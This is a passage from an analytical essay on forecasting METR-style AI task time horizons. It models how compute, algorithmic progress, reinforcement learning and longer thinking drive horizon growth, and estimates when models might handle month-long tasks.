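A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Ord estimates that tokens generated per task have grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. GPT-5's horizon is about 4,000 times GPT-2's, so tokens per minute of human work may have risen about 25-fold, and longer tasks would account for the rest. This 25-fold estimate is crude, but it shows why a forecaster should not enter the whole increase in tokens as T.

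Redwood Research and Ord disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from extra effort. Redwood suspects that progress during 2025 came mostly from models becoming able to do longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction without testing it. Ord finds that models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour of human work, both at their cheapest point and near their plateau. This is evidence that effort is rising, but it covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models are doubtful. Cost curves for many more models would settle the disagreement.

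### Horizons without a chain of thought

Forbidding chain-of-thought reasoning is one way to take thinking out of the comparison. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this and found the three-minute horizon for GPT-5.5 and the yearly doubling since 2019 mentioned earlier. That trend spans the arrival of RL and applies the same restriction to old and new models, so it seems to be the series a forecaster needs.

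The three-minute horizon is not comparable with the horizons in the fit, though. Extrapolating back from three minutes at one doubling a year gives about 22 seconds for 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4's horizon on METR's tasks is about four minutes, 11 times as long. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, and some from METR's scaffold, which lets even older models work in several steps.

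The growth rates also differ. METR's horizons rose 120-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while doubling every year would give only a 16-fold rise. If the choice of tasks doesn't explain this gap, models were already getting better at working in steps before RL trained them to reason at length. Forbidding all written reasoning would then remove an ability that earlier models also had, and a forecaster who treated the remainder as the gain from training would set k too low.

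Horizons measured without a chain of thought may also barely reflect RL. Epoch AI notes that the reasoning a model can do in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, appears to be growing exponentially, and that this growth does not seem to come from RL but might require larger models. These horizons are therefore a better check on A·C, the effective compute from before RL, than on k. The closest match to an older model is the reasoning model with extended thinking turned off but still able to use tools and write out ordinary steps.

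### Choosing a budget

For its headline horizons, METR aims to set a token limit high enough for performance to level off, rather than fixing the number of tokens, and checks after the runs whether the limit was sufficient. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, 32 million tokens per attempt. This was more than METR had ever allowed before, partly because the scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. A forecast of METR's headline horizon should therefore include the gain from longer thinking. A forecast for a fixed budget should exclude any gain that needs more tokens than the budget allows.

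The token budget can change the measured growth rate of the time horizon as well as its level. Suppose an older model has a one-hour horizon at any budget, and a model released a year later reaches two hours with 2 million tokens and four hours with 20 million. The horizon doubles in twelve months at the small budget and in six at the large one. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the estimated doubling rate depends partly on the chosen budget. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that cyber models since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, which earlier models mostly could not.

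A very large token budget can make a horizon impossible to measure. AISI caps its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Horizons measured under the cap understate what the models can do, but they can be compared across models.

The effect of the token limit depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points. Success on the cyber tasks was still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens. METR's suite contains both software and cyber tasks, so a single limit may be high enough for some of its tasks but too low for others.

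Limiting tokens also gives different results from limiting dollars. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, since each GPT-5.2 token costs more. A token limit is better for isolating the effect of training, and a dollar limit is better for predicting what people will use, although the same money buys more capability each year.

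METR (2026) warns that a model's results after the first million tokens of a long run are comparable with those of a separate run on a small token budget only if the model would have behaved the same way in both. Some models on METR's curves submit their answer only when reminded that their tokens are running out. Because METR counts unfinished runs as failures, cutting these models' long runs short makes their horizons at a small budget look too low.

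For a model whose thinking can be switched off, the split then takes four steps.

1. Choose a token or cost limit per attempt before looking at the results, and state it with the forecast. Say whether it includes the text the model reads, how many answers the model may submit, and whether it learns if they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not.
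2. Within that limit, measure the base model and the reasoning model with extended thinking off. The ratio of their horizons, raised to the power 1/γ, is the k from training. Compare their token counts too, because the reasoning model may still write more.
3. Turn extended thinking on without changing the limit. The ratio of the new horizon to the previous one is the gain from thinking. Report both horizons.
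4. Give the base model more tokens. If its horizon does not move, as with GPT-4o, the gain from thinking depends on training, and a forecaster cannot add it to a model that has not had the RL.

Where METR has published only one horizon, the forecaster has to borrow a split from the Claude comparison and should try more than one.

### A tenfold gain, half of it from thinking

Suppose a base model has a horizon of 20 minutes, and its reasoning version has a total k of 10 when it thinks at length. If half of the gain on a log scale comes from thinking, training alone has a k of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. At γ = 0.454, training multiplies the horizon by 3.2^0.454, or about 1.7, which gives 34 minutes. Thinking multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which gives 57 minutes. If γ is between 0.3 and 0.5, each factor is between 1.4 and 1.8.

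Using Ord's shares instead attributes less to training. They are shares of percentage points, so applying them to the logarithm of k is only approximate.

| Thinking's share of the tenfold gain | k from training | Horizon from training alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 50% (Epoch AI) | 3.2 | 1.7 times |
| 63% (Ord, GPQA Diamond) | 2.3 | 1.5 times |
| 82% (Ord, MATH level 5) | 1.5 | 1.2 times |
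| 92% (Ord, Mock AIME) | 1.2 | 1.1 times |

A forecast that includes a separate factor of 1.7 for longer thinking needs to use k = 3.2. Using k = 10 would count longer thinking twice and multiply the horizon by 4.8 instead of 2.8.

The split matters most when forecasting the next model. If another round of RL brings the same gain from training but the model thinks no longer than before, the horizon rises from 57 minutes to 96. A forecaster who attributed the whole tenfold gain to training would predict 162 minutes.

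## Projecting horizons forward and putting dates on them

To turn the horizon formula into a forecast, a forecaster needs a growth rate for each input. For H = a(A·k·C)^γ, the growth equation behind the power law gains a term for k:

growth rate of H = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A + growth rate of k)

These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that quadruples every year has a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding the rates is equivalent to multiplying the yearly factors. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about 4-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. If k stays the same, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At γ = 0.454 the horizon then grows by a factor of 14^0.454, or about 3.3, each year, so it doubles every seven months.

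METR also measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but this match is not evidence for the formula. Whitfill and colleagues derived their estimate of 3.5-fold annual algorithmic progress from that trend, so putting it back into the equation with similar compute growth must reproduce the trend. The result would match even if γ were wrong. With γ at 0.3, the same calculation gives algorithmic progress of about 13-fold a year, and the doubling time is again seven months.

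If compute growth drops to 2-fold a year while algorithms keep improving as before, the equation gives a doubling time of 9.4 months with the first pair of values (γ = 0.454 and 3.5-fold algorithmic progress) and 8.5 months with the second (γ = 0.3 and 13-fold).

Growth rates from another source give about the same pace. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026. Multiplying the two rates gives 13-fold growth a year, which leads to a horizon doubling time of 7.1 months. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, so this is a weak check.

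All these figures are far too low to explain the recent pace. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 8-fold a year, which at γ = 0.454 requires nearly 100-fold annual growth in effective compute. Compute and algorithms together account for 14-fold growth. A forecast depends heavily on where the remaining factor of seven comes from and how long it can last.

### The catch-up argument

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the reinforcement learning (RL) compute. No company can increase its total training compute that fast, so RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of the total. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that once RL compute caught up with total training compute, its growth would have to slow to about 4-fold a year. He expected it to catch up by about 2026.

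How soon RL compute catches up with pre-training compute depends on where it starts. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three powers of ten a year while total compute gains 0.6, so the gap closes by 2.4 powers of ten a year. Starting from 20% of pre-training compute, Epoch AI's early figure for DeepSeek's R1, RL catches up in three to four months. Starting from 0.2%, which is closer to what DeepSeek later reported, it takes a little over a year. In practice RL's growth would have to slow earlier, because RL uses far more chip time per operation than pre-training.

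The growth equation shows how catching up changes the doubling time. The table below uses Ord's exchange rate, under which k grows as the cube root of RL compute, and 2.4-fold growth for A, which is what remains after removing RL's contribution.

| | RL grows tenfold every four months | RL grows 4-fold a year, like total compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in C | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Yearly growth in A, without RL | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
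| Yearly growth in k | 10-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 96-fold | 15-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.0 months | 6.7 months |

The first column matches the recent pace almost exactly, partly by luck. If k grew as RL compute to the power of two thirds, which is also plausible, horizons would have doubled every 2.7 months during the catch-up, faster than METR measured. The table also leaves out longer thinking, which must explain some of the recent gains. But for any reasonable exchange rate, growth in k slows sharply once RL compute can grow only as fast as the budget.

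If growth then returns to its old rate, the lasting effect of RL is to move the whole trend earlier by

shift in years = ln k / (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The elasticity γ cancels out of the shift because it scales the gain from RL and the trend equally. If k is 10 and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the shift is 0.87 years, or ten and a half months. One forum commenter who made the catch-up argument in 2025 likewise expected a single shift of less than a year. If k were 100, the calculated shift would double to 21 months.

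*METR Time Horizons* restated the argument in 2026. It estimates that horizons have recently grown about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project leaned toward the same view at the end of 2025, because scores on other benchmarks had started rising faster at about the same time as horizons. A shared cause, such as RL, explains that better than anything specific to time horizons.

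Later data from OpenAI suggest that the table's first column gives pre-training too much credit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, reviews the pre-training losses OpenAI published for its models. The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If the loss is a fair measure of A·C, OpenAI's effective pre-training compute barely grew in the years when its horizons went from minutes to hours. Nearly all of that rise would then have come from RL, longer thinking and other later training.

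The second part of the curve matters more for a forecast. Pre-training began to improve again around when RL was expected to run out of room to scale, so the pace may not slow all the way back to one doubling every seven months. But the data are not very firm. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of held-out text, a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the numbers, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

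### Slower growth in compute

After the catch-up, the pace depends on the total budget. Whitfill and colleagues built their model to work out what happens to horizons if that budget grows more slowly. Its main idea is that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of compute also slows A. With E for the compute spent on experiments,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) · E^λ

where λ and φ are positive constants. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^φ. More experiments raise it, and past progress lowers it, because the easy ideas have gone. The rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

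growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues expect A to settle near this rate within months of a change in E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research and development (R&D) compute, then

growth rate of H = γ(1 + λ/φ) × growth rate of R&D compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. In the earlier example, where algorithms kept improving at full speed, it rose only to 9.4 months. The paper's rates of 4-fold and 3.5-fold growth imply that λ/φ is about 0.9. The paper also cites a separate estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

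Whitfill and colleagues project horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth at OpenAI, so their dates do not require γ. The ratio is close to 1, since OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. For future compute, they use OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025, and keep the 2029–2030 growth rate after that. They also assume that the computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

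Under these assumptions, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date from a straight extrapolation. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is behind the 50% horizon and more of its growth falls in the slow years after 2028. Longer tasks are also delayed more, because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in those years.

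The delays also grow if the elasticity falls as compute rises, as the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues reran the forecast with a bending curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. With a bend, each further doubling of the horizon requires more compute, and compute grows slowly after 2028.

OpenAI's projections are now over a year old, but forecasters can replace them, since the researchers' web app converts any path of spending or FLOP into a path of time horizons.

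In 2025 Epoch AI gave reasons to expect compute growth to slow, whatever any one company plans. It argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but will fund roughly a tenfold increase and look at the returns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning and use. OpenAI's compute, then worth over $15 billion, had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times delay this to about 2035. Some projects are much faster, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days to build, but Epoch AI doubted that there would be enough of them to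 prevent the slowdown.

Developers can postpone the effect on training runs by giving them a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another year or two. It would slow algorithmic progress only a little at first. In the version of their forecast with a bend, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of R&D compute. Raising that to a fifth doubles C but reduces E by only a ninth, so with λ/φ at 0.95, effective compute is still 1.8 times as large. A forecaster who sees training runs growing quickly for a year should therefore check whether total R&D compute is growing too, since training's share cannot rise for long.

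The forum commenter who expected a shift of less than a year also allowed for a slowdown. Data centers of about one gigawatt, due in 2026, would keep training compute on trend through the models of 2027. The commenter thought five-gigawatt sites, at about $200 billion each, were more likely in 2029–2031 than in 2028. With both effects included, the commenter expected the models of 2030–2032 to reach the time horizons that the old trend predicts for 2030, which are above one month at 50% reliability but below it at 80%. This is a little earlier than Whitfill and colleagues' date, mostly because the commenter credits RL with a year of progress.

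### When AI speeds up the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the amount of research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. The paper uses an estimate that labor accounts for about two thirds of the input to research at OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6-fold a year. With labor included, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, human and AI labor together would have to grow nearly 7-fold a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, and that rate is impossible for a human workforce but perhaps not for copies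 of a model.

Kwa's note models the effect more directly. If AI does a share f of research tasks very quickly and people do the rest, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a labor speedup of 1.3 to 2 times. Total progress speeds up by less than this because labor is only one input in his model. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

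METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gave the first detailed look inside a company. Its main finding, according to the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers think about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in R&D, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

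If horizons follow the same pattern, doubling the growth rate halves the doubling time, whatever γ is. The four-month doubling time of 2024 and 2025 would fall to two months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would exceed one month of work by autumn, far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR considers its suite reliable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

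A forecaster should be careful about building this into A. METR's finding is about one company, Anthropic, and includes models it had not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the finding is direct evidence against leaving AI labor out, and Whitfill and colleagues' dates are now best read as a forecast for the case where this acceleration fades or never affects time horizons.

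### Easier doublings, harder doublings and calendar time

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. In a power law, every doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lets that multiple grow or shrink with each doubling. In its central setting the multiple shrinks, so the horizon grows faster than a power of effective compute. The reasoning is that AI systems will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, whereas a power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of compute.

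Suppose effective compute grows steadily, the next doubling takes T months, and each doubling after it takes q times as long as the last. Then n doublings take

T(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If q is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total time of T/(1 − q). If T is seven months and q is 0.9 (an invented value), the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

| Value of q | Time for 3.8 doublings | Time for 17 doublings |
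| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (each doubling easier) | 23 months | 5 years |
| 1 (power law) | 27 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 (each doubling harder) | 31 months | 24 years |

The value of q hardly matters over a few doublings, but over many it matters more than anything else. Kwa reports that changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the model's date for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter. Past data do not settle it either. The bend that Whitfill and colleagues found is only weak evidence that later doublings are harder, and the case that they are easier is mainly theoretical.

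AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo revised the current doubling time in the model from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland to 4.5. Using 4.5 months instead of 4 moves Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder from June to October 2028. For the 80% horizon such a coder needs, Kokotajlo's median is one year and Lifland's is 125 years. By AI Futures Project's calculation, then switching to the longer horizon moves the date only to December 2029, which adds seven doublings in fourteen months. This speed is possible only because the model assumes that doublings get easier and that AI accelerates the research. With a plain exponential and his other settings from December 2025, Kokotajlo got 2034, or 2030 with a four-month doubling time.

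One critic of the model would plot horizons against calendar time instead of effective compute, by analogy with computer chips. Before about 2010, Moore's law fitted cumulative investment in semiconductors better than yearly investment, and calendar time slightly better still. Many factors speed up or slow down a technology's progress, and they may roughly cancel out unless one becomes very large. The critic accepts that the trend would break if investment stopped or if AI greatly accelerated research.

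Another commenter replied that the cases differ because chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them, whereas a model's ability depends on the scale of its inputs. Kokotajlo's model aside, it is also hard to see why a complete stop in investment would break the trend but a moderate slowdown would leave it unchanged. Calendar time is a good axis as long as inputs grow steadily, and since 2019 they mostly have. The choice of axis matters a great deal for forecasts beyond 2028, when compute may depart from its trend.

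Extrapolating on compute or on calendar time gives nearly the same date for one-month tasks. In 2025, a forum commenter asked o3 to guess the effective compute of OpenAI's models, then read off the chart that one-month tasks would require 3.5 orders of magnitude more than o3. At one order of magnitude a year, the rate people assumed before reasoning models, that means early 2029. The commenter warned that the guesses did not really make sense, but two other calculations, both starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, give similar dates. The date is January 2029 if γ is 0.454 and compute grows 14-fold a year, and February 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months. All three forecasts continue the same old trend, so their agreement adds no support to any of them.

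### From Claude Opus 4.6 to a month of work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

At seven months per doubling, this takes 26.6 months, until April 2028, while at four months per doubling it takes 15.2 months, until May 2027. If the faster pace ends with 2026, as one would expect from the catch-up argument, there are 2.7 doublings in the first eleven months or so, and the remaining 1.1 take nearly eight more months, until August 2027.

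A "month" has to mean a working month here. Using the 730 hours of a calendar month instead adds 2.1 doublings, or about 15 months at the slower pace.

The forecast for 80% reliability starts from a lower horizon because METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, a difference of 2 to 2.6 doublings. Models would then complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability in early 2028 if horizons double every four months, or in the second half of 2029 or slightly earlier if they double every seven. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reached a similar date from an earlier starting point, with a doubling time of 170 days and a wait of about four years.

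The next table starts from the slower forecast (C growing 4-fold a year, A 3.5-fold, γ = 0.454 and no further change in k) and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Doubling time | Date of one-month tasks at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.9 months | April 2028 |
| γ = 0.5 | 6.3 months | February 2028 |
| γ = 0.3 | 10.5 months | June 2029 |
| k rises 2.2-fold, once | 6.9 months | Around the end of 2027 |
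| k rises 10-fold, once | 6.9 months | June 2027 |
| C grows 2-fold a year, A as before | 9.4 months | January 2029 |
| C grows 2-fold a year, A slows in proportion | 13.9 months | June 2030 |
| Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours | 6.9 months | January 2029 |
| Opus 4.6's true horizon is 66 hours | 6.9 months | November 2026 |

The date depends more on γ than on k. Varying γ across its plausible range shifts the date by 16 months, while a tenfold rise in k brings it forward by ten and a half months. Ten times as much RL would raise k only 2.2-fold at Ord's rate, which brings the date forward by three and a half months. The forecast needs no adjustment for the gain RL has already brought, because Opus 4.6 is a reasoning model and its 12-hour horizon includes that gain. Multiplying that horizon by the k of the first reasoning models would count the gain twice. A forecaster who starts from a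 model without RL needs to apply the full k.

The effect of γ also disappears if the forecaster re-estimates A for each γ so that the two together match the past trend. The doubling time then goes back to about seven months and the date to April 2028. This holds only while compute keeps growing as it did, so γ still matters if that growth changes.

Compute growth affects the date more than any other input to the equation. If it falls to 2-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows with it, the date moves more than two years later. This row assumes that growth falls immediately. OpenAI's projections have compute growth slowing only around 2028, after the faster forecasts have passed the one-month mark, so the projected slowdown would barely affect them.

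The starting value is just as uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. A horizon would take 26 months to grow from 5 to 66 hours at the slower pace and 15 months at the faster one. Better estimates of γ would not narrow this interval. A forecaster can reduce the error by starting from a line through several recent models instead of the latest one. This is especially useful here because Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

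The dates apply to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and results that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A forecast for that kind of work needs its own starting value and doubling time.

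## Comparing the forecasts with measured horizons

METR's public tracker lists horizons on TH1.1 for models from GPT-4 onwards. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table shows which values date from before the correction.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
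| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before |
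| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | | After |

The older values come from METR's January 2026 release of TH1.1. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Timothy Lee notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its horizons are therefore on a new scale and don't belong in this table.

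The change from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how much measured horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Changes like these make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

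### A back-test from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The AI Futures Project's model puts GPT-5 at about 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. With γ at 0.454, the formula predicts

3.5 × 10,000^0.454 ≈ 229 minutes

for GPT-5, and METR measured 214. Other slopes do worse.

| Slope | Predicted horizon for GPT-5 | Prediction divided by measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 55 minutes | 0.26 |
| 0.454 | 229 minutes | 1.07 |
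| 0.509 | 380 minutes | 1.8 |
| 0.694 | 2,090 minutes | 9.8 |

The slope of 0.694 fails the test badly, as expected, because using it here counts algorithmic progress twice. The slope of 0.509 forecasts 380 minutes for GPT-5, which is within METR's interval, so the test does not rule it out. Allowing for the errors in both measured horizons, any slope between about 0.34 and 0.56 passes.

The near-perfect match at 0.454 also depends on the task suite. On TH1, GPT-4's horizon is 5.4 minutes, which gives a prediction of 354 minutes for GPT-5, but the measured horizon is 138 minutes. An elasticity of 0.35 fits the two measured horizons. A forecaster who ran the same test in 2025 would have concluded that 0.454 was too high.

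The test may be partly circular. The value of γ comes from the Llama and Qwen families, so GPT-5 had no influence on it, but the effective-compute figure of 10,000 is more doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, and even a known FLOP count would leave out A, which researchers can only infer from what models achieve. If the modelers estimated GPT-5's effective compute partly from its abilities, the forecast relied on some of the same information it was meant to predict.

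One can use general growth rates instead of the 10,000. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold, effective compute rises about 560-fold in the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the predicted horizon is only 62 minutes. If RL is treated as a separate factor, k, and A grows 2.4-fold a year, a k of 10 raises the prediction to 117 minutes, at the bottom of METR's interval. Matching the measured 214 minutes requires a k of about 38. That is plausible if GPT-5 had far more RL than o1 and thought for longer, but the value was chosen to fit the measurement. If A·C had not grown between the two models, k would have to be about 8,600 to match it.

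GPT-4 is also an awkward starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refits METR's data with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. It finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the extreme case where a model could go from 3.5 to 30 minutes with no extra compute, the whole 10,000-fold increase in compute would have gone into raising the horizon from 30 to 214 minutes, which implies an elasticity of 0.21. The true effect is smaller, but a constant elasticity still describes the range that models crossed in 2024 poorly.

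### Running the formula backwards

A forecaster can also work backwards from the measured doubling times to the yearly growth in effective compute needed to produce them. The last column of the table divides that growth factor by 14, the yearly factor from compute and algorithms at their earlier rates of growth.

| Doubling time | Data | Growth in horizon per year | Growth in effective compute needed | Left to explain |
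| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | TH1, 2019–2025 | 3.6-fold | 17-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 165 days | TH1, since 2023 | 4.6-fold | 29-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 131 days | TH1.1, since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 71-fold | 5-fold |
| 4 months | Several later estimates | 8-fold | 97-fold | 7-fold |
| 109 days | TH1, since 2024 | 10-fold | 170-fold | 12-fold |
| 89 days | TH1.1, since 2024 | 17-fold | 530-fold | 38-fold |

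Dividing by a small γ in the exponent magnifies every difference. For models since 2024, changing the task suite alone raises the unexplained factor from 12 to 38. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, lengthening the 89-day doubling time by 10% cuts the unexplained factor from 38 to about 21, and shortening it by 10% raises the factor to about 76.

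Stating the gap as a multiple of the horizon is safer because the multiple doesn't depend on γ. The yearly growth factor of horizons is 2.4 times what compute and algorithms would explain if horizons double every four months, and 5.2 times if they double every 89 days.

RL could fill the gap for a while. If A grows 2.4-fold a year, a rate chosen to avoid counting RL twice, k has to grow about 10-fold a year for the four-month pace and 55-fold for the 89-day pace. RL compute grew 1,000-fold a year between o1 and o3, and Ord estimated in October 2025 that it had grown about a millionfold in total. If k is proportional to R^δ, a 1,000-fold increase in R at Ord's δ of 1/3 raises k 10-fold, enough for the four-month pace. The 89-day pace needs a δ of 0.58, which is still within the plausible range. If half the gain on a log scale comes from longer thinking, a δ of 0.29 is enough even for the 89-day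 pace.

None of this can continue once RL compute grows only 4-fold a year, because at a δ of 2/3, k would then grow 2.5-fold a year, far short of 10-fold.

Alternatively, γ itself may have changed. If effective compute still grows 14-fold a year, a four-month doubling time requires a γ of 0.79, and an 89-day doubling time requires a γ of 1.08. Measured horizons alone are not enough to distinguish a higher γ from a growing k, because both affect the horizon through the same product. Comparing reasoning models of several sizes trained with the same recipe could distinguish them. A slope still near 0.45 across these models would mean that RL had moved them along the old curve, while a slope near 0.8 would mean that RL had made the curve steeper.

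### Tests for a break in the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: METR's TH1.1 horizons on a log scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number but, unlike METR's horizons, isn't tied to how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, using only the earlier models, and scored each curve by its error on models released in the following six months, which penalizes overfitting. It then added the next model and repeated the procedure.

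Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up relative to a single straight line. The best overall fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. It also warns that RL, reasoning tokens and larger inference budgets arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

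WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models in that test get no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that RL has not focused on such conditions. However, the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

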